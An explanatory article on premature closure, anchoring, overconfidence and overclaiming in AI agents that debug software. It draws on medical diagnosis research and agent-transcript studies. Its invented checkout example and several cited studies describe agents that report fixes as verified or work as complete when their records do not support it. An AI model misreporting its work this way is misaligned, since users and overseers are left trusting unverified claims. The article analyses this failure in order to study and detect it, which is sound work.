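# Premature closure and inflated certainty in AI-assisted debugging and investigation

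## What premature closure and inflated certainty are

Premature closure means accepting an explanation and ending the search for others before the evidence has ruled out the serious alternatives. The term comes from medicine, where it describes a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too soon. It also applies to AI agents, which are language models that debug software, investigate outages or carry out research with little supervision. Inflated certainty means stating a conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows. The two faults are easy to confuse because they often occur in the same piece of work.

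### A debugging session

In an invented example, customers of an online shop click "pay", wait thirty seconds and get a timeout error. The owner asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent finds the timeouts in the server log, then lists the running processes and sees the checkout service using 91% of its memory allowance. It writes that memory exhaustion is the root cause, doubles the allowance, restarts the service and sends one test payment, which goes through in a fifth of a second. Then it tells the owner that it has found and fixed the root cause, verified the fix and resolved the timeouts.

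Four hours later the timeouts are back. The real fault was in the code that talks to the database. The service has a pool of twenty database connections, and whenever a customer cancelled a payment midway, the code failed to return one to the pool. Once all twenty were gone, new requests queued for a connection that never came free, and the queue filled the memory. The bigger memory allowance only made room for a longer queue. The test payment worked because the restart had cleared the queue and refilled the pool.

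An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, sees the result, and uses it to choose the next action. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, describes the loop as thought, action and observation. The *transcript* is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results in one session (some papers say trajectory or trace). The *final report* is the message in which the agent tells the user what it did and found. In this example, the timeouts are the *symptom*. The *root cause* is the fault that produced the symptoms and whose removal stops them. Every candidate cause is a *hypothesis* until the evidence singles one out.

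Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who keep large systems running, describes troubleshooting as repeatedly proposing possible causes and testing them. An engineer can compare the state of the system with each hypothesis, or change the system in a controlled way and observe the result. The best tests are *discriminating tests*, whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Suppose an application cannot reach its database, and either the network has failed or the database is refusing connections. Logging in to the database with the application's own credentials can refute the second hypothesis. In the checkout case, someone could cancel a payment midway and count the open connections before and after. The count would be one higher if there were a leak, but not if the problem were only a shortage of memory. The agent's test payment could not distinguish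 between these hypotheses, because a fresh restart would have let the payment through under either one.

### Five faults that can occur separately

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, define premature closure as accepting a hypothesis early and then cutting short the consideration of alternatives. They object to calling it a bias. They see it as a result of someone's confidence in an early hypothesis, and they attribute the problem to whatever produced that confidence. On this reading, the term describes what happened to the search without explaining why it happened.

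Premature closure can occur in a long session. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software documentation, found no clear relationship between the type of reasoning failure and session length, since an agent may stop investigating early and then spend a great deal of effort drafting and polishing. The checkout agent could have spent fifty more steps tuning memory settings. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, defines the failure as not considering other options after committing to an answer, together with reasoning that shows no balanced look at the candidates. It explicitly exempts a writer who puts the conclusion first and then gives a complete supporting analysis.

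*Anchoring* means giving an early hypothesis, or an early piece of information, too much weight when later evidence arrives. The checkout agent would be anchoring if it kept investigating, found all twenty database connections in use, and still concluded that memory pressure must be slowing the queries down. It would have continued searching without revising its hypothesis to fit the new evidence. Usage of the term varies. Riddell and colleagues' list of sixteen reasoning failures has separate entries for weak evidence and for failure to revise a contradicted belief, but its entry for anchoring also covers neglect of alternatives, which other writers would call premature closure.

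*Confirmation bias* affects which evidence an agent looks for or credits. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) describes it as ignoring the evidence against an initial diagnosis. An agent has the same problem if it searches the log for "memory", finds forty warnings and never searches for "connection". This could happen late in an investigation, even if the agent reached its hypothesis after a fair survey of the evidence. The faults can also reinforce one another. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how this happens in doctors. Doctors who have anchored on a wrong first idea need more data for and against it to recover, but premature closure cuts that adjustment short, and confirmation bias leads them to spend the time on selected evidence.

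*Overconfidence* is being surer than one's accuracy warrants. It is a failure of *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. For example, an agent that states 90% confidence in each of a hundred diagnoses and gets sixty right is overconfident. An agent can be overconfident even after a thorough search. It might examine memory, network, database and recent code changes, find that two causes are about equally likely, report all of this accurately, and still state 95% confidence in one of them.

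*Overclaiming* means reporting work, evidence or success that the transcript does not support. An agent can overclaim even when it does everything else well. For example, it might find the leak, demonstrate it, fix it and run a few small tests, then falsely report that it also tested the service under full production load. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and describe successful work inaccurately.

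An agent can also stop investigating too early without overstating its certainty. It might stop at the memory reading and write that it raised the limit, looked at nothing else, and expects the timeouts may return. The investigation is poor, but the report is honest, so the owner knows the problem may not be fixed. *AgentSWE* (2026), which sets coding agents the task of building other agents, compared final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

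An agent can also close too early and still be right, for example by guessing the leak from the first log line and looking no further. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) therefore separate whether an agent's process has stabilised from whether its result is correct. They ran one model ten times on each of a set of questions and compared its internal states partway through. On this measure, the questions it reliably answered correctly overlapped with those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. They use "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents useful revision.

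### Three claims in a final report

The checkout agent's report contained three claims that each need their own evidence, though a reader could easily take them for one: that the agent did what it described, that it found the cause, and that the problem is solved.

The claim "I did this" needs a record of the action and of its effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The booking succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. Claims of this kind are also often only partly true. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. Of the three claims, this one usually takes the least *verification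 effort*, the time and attention a person spends checking what an agent reports.

Claiming to have found the cause of a failure requires evidence that distinguishes it from other possible causes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent working on an audio player that produced no sound. An earlier assessment had suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent dropped the "might" and asserted that the component produced a stream with no audio in it, although none of its observations had separated that component from the rest of the chain. The agent had successfully built a replacement, but this showed only that the code compiled, and the silence occurred when the code ran. According to Google's guide, proving a cause means reproducing the failure at will, but engineers often cannot do this in a live system, where several factors may be needed jointly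 and further downtime may be unacceptable. They often find only probable causes, and an agent that reports a probable cause as the definite cause is overclaiming.

A problem is solved only if the symptom is gone under the conditions in which it used to appear. Agents usually offer a passing test as evidence, but a test supports the claim only for what it exercises. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. It ran the plugin alone against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that startup would no longer hang, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. An accurate report would have given the mock result and added that the agent had not checked startup in the real program.

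Professional test suites have the same limit. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls the tests that developers write for a bug fix necessary but insufficient, because an incorrect fix can also pass them. Some tests never run the code that the fix affects. Others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example in which a requested change to the function escape() also requires a change downstream in urlize(), which handles web addresses. The tests check only the output of escape(), so a fix that leaves urlize() unchanged passes them all.

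For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote mathematically precise specifications of the correct behaviour for 500 real software issues from a standard benchmark, then checked fixes by the model Claude Opus 4.8 against them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still flawed. These missed flaws matter for measurement as well as for users, because a test suite is the usual *grader* for coding agents. A grader is the program, person or model that scores an agent's output in training or evaluation.

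Either the second or the third claim can be true without the other. A restart may end an outage permanently without anyone learning what caused it, and a correct diagnosis may lead to a repair that misses half the affected code.

### When stopping early is reasonable

The shop loses sales while the agent searches for the cause. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should ignore the instinct to hunt for the root cause and first get the system working as well as circumstances allow. By that standard, restarting the checkout service two minutes in was a good move. Google also tells engineers to preserve evidence along the way, and a careful agent would have saved the state of the stuck connections before the restart wiped it.

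How much certainty an action needs depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because untreated malaria can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) expresses the rule as a ratio. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *F* the harm of acting when it is false, and *M* the harm of failing to act when it is true. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*).

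In the checkout case, with invented numbers, doing nothing causes 9 units of harm in lost sales if memory is the cause, and a needless restart causes 1. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), so a 10% suspicion justifies the restart. Another possible remedy is to delete the customers' saved baskets, which take up much of the memory and which nobody can restore. If a mistaken deletion causes 81 units of harm, the threshold rises to 81/(81 + 9), or 90%.

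The same arithmetic shows when another check is worth making. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* holds that a further tuberculosis test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that memory is the cause, and it has a check that comes out positive nine times in ten if memory is the cause and two times in ten if it is not. A positive result raises the probability to about 91%, and a negative one lowers it to about 23%. Both figures are above the 10% threshold for restarting, so an agent deciding whether to restart may as well skip the check. For the deletion, the result would determine whether the agent should go ahead.

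So "premature" means too early for the stakes. Stopping a search at 70% confidence may be reasonable before a restart, but it is far too early before an irreversible deletion. The threshold applies only to the decision to act. An agent that restarts the service on a 70% hypothesis still has a 70% hypothesis when it writes its report, or less if the timeouts return, and the urgency of the restart doesn't make the hypothesis an established cause.

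Weighing the harms is a judgement, usually the user's to make. Jacobs and colleagues asked two groups of health professionals about the same decision, whether to switch an HIV patient to second-line treatment. The weights one group gave the harms implied a threshold of about 24%, and the other group's implied more than 40%. People will disagree in the same way about whether some agents stopped too soon, though they are unlikely to disagree about the baskets.

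### Overclaiming and lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted, but the most common ones require an intention to deceive. By those definitions, the checkout agent lied only if it intended to deceive. An earlier version of the entry favours the philosopher Bernard Williams's definition, that a liar asserts something he believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with the model's own belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth.

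An honest statement can be untrue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on a linesman and honestly repeats his mistaken offside call. If the checkout agent had no doubt that memory was to blame, its statement about the cause was the same kind of mistake. If it had written in its reasoning that the fix would probably fail, and then told the owner that the timeouts were resolved, the case for calling that a lie would be much stronger, though someone would still have to show intent to deceive.

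Overclaiming doesn't require belief or intent. A reader can identify it by checking whether the transcript supports the final report. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records in scope or certainty, and they note that the second kind may still be true. The agent overclaimed when it called the fix verified on the basis of one payment, and this would have been so even if the timeouts had never come back.

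## What research on medical diagnosis found

Medical researchers have studied premature closure since at least the 1980s. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students summaries of three cases and asked them to list all of each patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, used a computer-based algorithm to audit patients' records in 35 cases and found 24 in which the diagnosis seemed unjustified in a way typical of premature closure. People at every level of training made these mistakes. Other physicians accepted the conclusions without question and based further tests and treatment on them.

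### A hundred errors, judged afterwards

Later papers rely heavily on *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) for the claim that premature closure is common. The study collected 100 diagnostic errors from voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews, and autopsies that contradicted the doctors' diagnosis. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed what contributed to each error. They found no fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case.

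Cognitive factors, meaning faults in a doctor's knowledge, data gathering or reasoning, contributed to 74% of the errors. System factors, such as poor communication and inefficient procedures, contributed to 65%, which means that many errors involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty knowledge was uncommon.

However, the reviewers already knew how each case had ended. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes the resulting hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* found this bias in doctors' judgements of acute care.

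Reviewers' judgments of premature closure are especially prone to hindsight bias. Every doctor who ends with the wrong diagnosis stopped before finding the right one, so a reviewer can describe almost any error as stopping too soon. Graber and colleagues collected only errors, so their sample can't show how often doctors stop just as early and are right.

Other retrospective studies reported anchoring most often. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* identified anchoring in 16 of 30 emergency cases and premature closure in ten. Anchoring also tended to come earlier in the sequence of mistakes. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 doctors to recall their most memorable error and say which of ten listed biases had affected it. Sixty per cent chose anchoring and 58.5% chose premature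 closure. These figures reflect the doctors' own views of their errors, prompted by a list of biases.

A more neutral measure is whether anyone considered the correct diagnosis. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found diagnostic errors in 52. In 40 of these, failure to consider the correct diagnosis contributed to the error. The doctors may have stopped looking, or they may not have known that the disease could present that way.

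### An experiment that timed the search

Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe premature closure as it happened. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases each, based on real patients. Each case had three versions, one without a distraction and two with a "salient distracting finding", a striking detail that suggests the wrong disease, at either the beginning or the end. In one case, a man with abdominal pain had cirrhosis of the liver, but his history included an operation for prostate cancer. The researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by the distraction.

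Each student saw a case only once and diagnosed four cases in each version. The medical history, the physical examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. The researchers divided these times by the number of words to make long and short cases comparable.

The researchers measured reading time because two accounts of how a distraction causes errors make opposite predictions about it. If the distraction leads students to close prematurely, they should pay less attention to the rest of the case and finish sooner. If it instead adds a hypothesis that competes with the others, students should take longer because they have to weigh the hypotheses against each other.

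| Version of the case | Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | Rate of errors matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distraction | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Distraction at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| Distraction at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Both distractions lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors that matched them. When the distraction came early, the students also spent about 11% less time per word. The competition account predicts more time per word, so for early distractions the result favours premature closure.

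Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias, and not only premature closure, could produce the shorter times, if students read the later screens mainly to verify what they already believed. The instructions to work as quickly as possible, and the advice that first impressions are often correct, may also have encouraged students to settle on a diagnosis early.

Students' accuracy did not differ significantly between early and late distractions, so a distraction can evidently mislead students without shortening their reading much. The researchers stress that only the early distraction shortened reading significantly, but the average reading time with the late distraction was exactly halfway between those for the other two conditions, so the evidence that timing made the difference is weak.

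Al Essa and colleagues found that students read faster and made more mistakes. They attribute premature closure to confidence, but their experiment did not measure how confident the students felt.

### Simulated emergencies

*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* was a pilot study of 25 Australian doctors in their first year after graduation. The doctors treated a patient simulator, which is closer to treating a deteriorating patient than reading a case on a screen is. Over 70 sessions, with actors playing the other staff, they handled emergencies that included internal bleeding after surgery and an overdose caused by a prescription error. The actor playing the nurse asked the doctors what they were thinking and why, and two critical care specialists later rated their reasoning from recordings.

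The raters identified anchoring in 76% of the sessions and premature closure in 79%, and the two tended to occur together. After adjustment for the type of emergency, doctors who anchored took longer to reach the diagnosis (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong less than 1% of the time). But the sample was small, with 25 doctors from one hospital, many of whom appeared in several sessions. The link between anchoring and slower diagnosis is also only a correlation. A difficult case might have caused a doctor both to fixate on one detail and to take longer.

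A collection of errors can't show how often premature closure ends in a correct diagnosis, but the same data give a minimum. The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions, and the raters saw premature closure in 55, so both must have happened in at least 42. At least three-quarters of the sessions with premature closure therefore ended with the right answer.

The raters recorded no overconfidence, but their ratings of it agreed so poorly that this is only weak evidence that it was absent. Overconfidence seems hard to judge by watching someone work.

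Unlike the pilot study, the randomised trial in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) could establish cause. Each of 156 Swiss medical students examined a simulated patient with a heart attack. Only the patient's opening answer varied. He said his family doctor had sent him in with either a medical emergency, a heart attack, or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

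Of the students who heard only "emergency", 92% diagnosed the heart attack, compared with 27% of those who heard "pulmonary embolism". Of the 52 students in the second group, 31 repeated the family doctor's diagnosis. When the researchers ran the same comparison with 44 physicians, the wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 95% to 65%.

The researchers gave students who heard the wrong diagnosis an extra minute to examine the suggestion. These students still asked no more questions than those who heard no suggestion. They typically asked only one question specific to pulmonary embolism, so they accepted the suggestion without testing it much.

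The researchers also counted how many participants either made the right diagnosis or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a heart recording that would probably have kept a misdiagnosed patient from harm. Among those given the wrong suggestion, 54% of the students and 91% of the physicians did at least one of these. Several physicians named the wrong disease but still ordered the electrocardiogram, which could have revealed the error.

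### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors settle on a diagnosis too soon. One side blames how doctors reason. Experienced doctors rely on heuristics, rules of thumb for recognising familiar patterns quickly, which sometimes mislead them. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede make a two-part case for this view, summarised on AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety site. They propose "debiasing", strategies for counteracting specific biases. Common versions include teaching doctors about the biases, giving them checklists, and having them write down alternative diagnoses.

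The other side blames missing knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know that coeliac disease can resemble inflammatory bowel disease won't consider coeliac disease, however long the search lasts. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, credit this argument to Norman and colleagues. Doctors with too little knowledge think of few alternatives, and to an observer this looks like premature closure. The two sides overlap. Silvia Mamede, a co-author of the case for debiasing, also led two of the main experiments on knowledge.

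Meyer and colleagues' trial supports the view that diagnostic errors come from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Among the students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who still reached the correct one had done no better on a knowledge test than those who didn't. Students who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to diagnose correctly, but knowing that these are typical signs of a heart attack did not make students more likely to ask about them.

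Another way to misuse evidence is to count findings that fit a hypothesis without checking whether they fit its rivals equally well. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, gave different versions of four cases to 55 residents who had already been taught how to update a probability correctly. Some versions included extra findings that were typical of a disease but did not help distinguish it from the alternatives. These findings nearly tripled the odds that residents would diagnose that disease, though they should have made no difference.

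Braun and colleagues had 88 medical students diagnose eight cases of breathlessness on a computer that logged which results they opened, then explain their diagnoses. The researchers attributed 40% of the 304 errors to inadequate knowledge or skills, such as misreading an X-ray, and only 10% to premature closure. They suggest that Graber and colleagues, who had less information about how the doctors in their study had reasoned, may have mistaken gaps in knowledge for other faults.

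Students know less than experienced doctors, though, and Braun and colleagues themselves raise a problem with the idea that lack of knowledge causes premature closure. If it did, premature closure should become rarer as doctors learn more, but it seems to become a more prominent cause of error with expertise. Part of the reason may be that other kinds of error become less common, which raises premature closure's share of the total.

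The knowledge that protects against bias may be quite specific. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) studied availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. They showed 62 Dutch medical residents cases with suggested diagnoses, followed by new cases that looked similar but had different causes. They then tested how well the residents knew the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases. In four cases where the bias could mislead them, residents with more of this knowledge wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 for the others.

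Both groups took slightly longer over the cases where they had been primed with a similar disease, about 79 seconds instead of 76. This slowdown fits the account in which hypotheses compete, but the students in the Emirates did the opposite. The experiments used different biases and different kinds of participants, so both results can be right, but they mean that spending less time on a case is not a general sign of biased diagnosis. The extra time also did not explain who succeeded, because residents with more and less knowledge slowed down equally.

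A trial in Brazil went further by changing what doctors knew. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) gave 91 residents a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, the residents listed what supported each possible diagnosis, what contradicted it and what they would have expected to find but didn't. They marked the findings that could distinguish the diseases and compared their work with that of experts. A week later, the researchers primed them with a misleading diagnosis from one of the two groups of diseases.

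Residents who had practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 on the misleading cases, and those who had practised on the other group scored 0.24. All the residents had done the same kind of exercise, so the higher scores came from something learned about those particular diseases, not from a general habit of careful comparison.

Training in reasoning has a weaker record. Mamede and colleagues report that courses on bias made doctors more aware of it but largely failed to change their performance. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a 2026 review, covers teaching about bias, checklists and practice cases. It finds that many such interventions have had little or no effect on accuracy, so there is little evidence here in favor of checklists.

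I don't think this shows that knowledge alone is enough, because a doctor can know which finding distinguishes one diagnosis from another and still never look for it.

Meyer and colleagues' students did that, while the Dutch residents slowed down and often lacked the fact that would have settled the matter. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* analysed how people reasoned through test questions and found biases in 59% of the items and flawed understanding in 61%, so the two must often have occurred together.

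### When a second look helps

An obvious remedy for doctors stopping too soon is to make them look again. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, tested this with nine experienced kidney specialists and six residents. Each doctor committed to a diagnosis after reading a brief description of the patient, then analysed the rest of the case and gave a final answer. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66%, and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Nearly all the changes of diagnosis that affected accuracy improved it.

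But the doctors also received new information between the two answers, and no control group received the same information without instructions to analyse it. Some or perhaps most of the improvement may have come from the new information. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, although the cases contained enough information to get them right.

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked 186 students to diagnose four cases. A control group gave only their first impressions. The other students also listed evidence for and against their first impression, proposed either two or six alternatives, and listed evidence for and against each before choosing a diagnosis. The students who reflected got 41% to 42% of the cases right, compared with 47% for the control group, a difference that could be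 due to chance. Reflection led students to correct 30 wrong diagnoses and abandon 40 right ones. It had no significant effect on their confidence.

The method failed when students had to choose a diagnosis from their lists. The correct one was listed in about 70% of the cases, but students chose it far less often because they couldn't tell that it was right. Asking for more alternatives would not have fixed this, since students who had to find six did no better than those who had to find two.

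A second look can improve a diagnosis without making the person better at judging how far to trust it. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* reports on an earlier trial by Mamede and colleagues in which reflection raised second-year residents' average score from 1.55 to 2.03. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection also made students more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions, but did not improve their calibration, because their confidence hardly changed.

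### What carries over to software agents

An agent investigating a fault is in much the same position as the doctors in these experiments. The first log file it reads may suggest a cause before it has seen any other evidence. Users often suggest a cause too, as the family doctor did in Meyer and colleagues' trial. A user who writes "probably a memory problem" in a bug report could mislead an agent in the same way, though only experiments on agents can show how often this happens.

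Feedback is weak in both medical diagnosis and debugging. In Watari and colleagues' survey, 40% of the memorable errors were discovered within hours, but others took months or years. An agent may finish its session before the fault returns, as the checkout agent did, and never learn that it was wrong. Dubeau and colleagues found that other physicians accepted premature conclusions without question, and the same probably happens when a developer or a second agent starts work from the first agent's diagnosis.

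The reasons doctors stop early may not apply to AI agents. Nearly half of the errors that Watari and colleagues collected happened in emergency departments, and many happened at night, when doctors may be tired and short of help. An agent doesn't get tired from lack of sleep. It also may not remember last week's case, which is what misleads a doctor with availability bias, or fear embarrassment. If agents do stop early, explaining why requires evidence about agents.

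Tiredness and hurry may not fully explain doctors' diagnostic errors. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected whether emergency physicians identified the diagnosis of interest, but time pressure did not. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no demonstrable effect. An early suggestion can apparently mislead a doctor who is neither rushed nor interrupted, so it is a more plausible source of error in AI agents than fatigue is.

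Agents are easier to study than doctors in one respect, because a reviewer can check an agent's transcript to see whether the agent ran a discriminating test before naming a cause. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* notes how difficult it is to observe or record a doctor's internal reasoning, and Al Essa and colleagues had to infer it from reading times. The reviewer still needs to guard against hindsight. Someone who already knows the bug will find the decisive clue obvious, and someone who reads only failed sessions won't see how often agents stop just as early and get the answer right.

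## How agents settle on a root cause too early

An agent investigating a fault forms a hypothesis from the first symptom, chooses a query, reads the result and decides whether to continue. A mistake at any step can affect later ones. If the first hypothesis is wrong, the agent looks in the wrong place, and what it finds there is often close enough to what it expected that it doesn't look elsewhere.

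### A finding that fits several causes

Suppose an online shop's payments are timing out, and past outages suggest three possible causes, exactly one of which is responsible. The agent starts by assigning a 50% probability to a memory leak (a program that keeps taking memory without releasing it), 30% to a network fault and 20% to an exhausted connection pool, the true cause in the checkout example. These numbers are invented.

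The agent's first query shows high memory use. With a memory leak, this would happen 90% of the time. But requests stuck waiting also use memory, so it would happen 60% of the time with a network fault and 80% with an exhausted pool.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The agent multiplies each cause's starting probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that cause were the true one, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These add up to 0.79, so the new probability of a memory leak is 0.45 / 0.79, or about 57%.

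The agent's second query shows a full queue of requests waiting for a database connection. Such a queue would appear 95% of the time if the pool were exhausted, but only 10% of the time with either of the other causes. By the same calculation, an exhausted pool is now clearly the most likely cause.

| Cause | At the start | After high memory use | After a full connection queue |
|---|---|---|---|
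| Memory leak | 50% | 57% | 21% |
| Network fault | 30% | 23% | 8% |
| Exhausted connection pool | 20% | 20% | 71% |

The first finding, high memory use, raised the probability of a memory leak by only seven points and left the probability of an exhausted pool unchanged. It feels decisive because the agent suspected a memory problem and found one. High memory use is only about 1.1 times as likely with a leak as with an exhausted pool, whereas a full queue is 9.5 times as likely with an exhausted pool as with a leak. An empty queue would also have been informative, cutting the probability of an exhausted pool from 20% to about 1%.

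The two queries lead to the same final probabilities in either order, unless the agent stops after the first result (premature closure) or gives the second too little weight (anchoring).

More searching doesn't help if it keeps turning up the same fact. Suppose the agent doesn't check the queue and instead confirms the high memory use three more times, in a chart, a list of processes and a log warning. The probability of a leak should stay at 57%. If the agent counted each confirmation as new evidence, it would raise the probability to 73%. It would then be about as sure of the wrong cause as it should have been of the right one after finding the full queue.

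### Five studies of agent transcripts

Several research groups have analysed agents' transcripts to see where investigations go wrong. Three studies concern cloud applications, which consist of many small programs called services. The services depend on one another, so a fault in one often causes errors in another. Riddell and colleagues gave agents a list of alerts, along with tools for exploring a map of the system. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents worked from telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request records that a running system produces.

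The other two studies concern source code. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the blocks of code responsible for real bugs in distributed systems, which run across many machines. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts to fix bugs in Python projects.

| Study | Task | Models | Runs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
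| Riddell and colleagues | Locate and classify 300 faults in two applications | Llama 3.2 and 3.3, Qwen 3 in two sizes, Command R+, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 48,000 | Right answer among three guesses for 36% of faults in the easier application, 9% in the harder |
| Kim and colleagues | Name the component, time and reason for 335 incidents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Solar Pro 2, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,675 | 12.5% fully correct |
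| Lu and colleagues | Name the faulty service in 500 incidents | Qwen3.5-plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,000 | 90% correct |
| Jiang and colleagues | Find the code behind 120 bugs | 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K2.6 and o4-mini | 6,120 | 73% of the responsible blocks found |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Fix 500 bugs | 14 models, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 9,374 | 79% fixed |

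The tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly. Only Jiang and colleagues tested models that were current in late 2026. The error rates in the other studies come from older or smaller models, and newer models may make the same mistakes less often.

### From the first symptom to the first hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues grouped their bugs by how much the bug report revealed about the faulty code. GPT-6 Astra found 95% of the responsible code when the report named a faulty function and 66% when it named no relevant code. Neither group's reports included a usable stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed.

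Some transcripts show that vague bug reports misled agents, though the bugs with vague reports may also be harder. One report about ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, focused on how the servers reach a majority. Agents often went straight to the folder with the majority code and searched only there. The fault was in a file outside that folder, so they missed it and reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

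Agents that start from telemetry can be misled by the most noticeable signal. In one of Lu and colleagues' incidents, a disk fault on a storage machine was slowing down an application. The agent blamed the advertising service, which was always noisy, and never examined the storage machines. Comparing the telemetry with data from before the incident would have shown that the noise was not new.

Lu and colleagues classified the errors in all 154 failed runs of one agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls the agent's loop. Of these runs, 104 used Qwen3.5-plus and 50 used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent trusted the most prominent anomaly too much in 33% of the Qwen failures and 42% of the Sonnet failures. It made no comparison with a healthy period in 52% of the Qwen failures and 26% of the Sonnet failures.

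Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in 40% of their runs, in which the agent treated the first anomaly it came across as the root cause and did not look for what had caused it.

Extra data can make the first hypothesis worse. Riddell and colleagues found that their agents were generally more accurate, by up to seven percentage points, without alerts about calls between services. With those alerts, the agents often focused on which service had called which and ignored other connections, such as which machine a service ran on.

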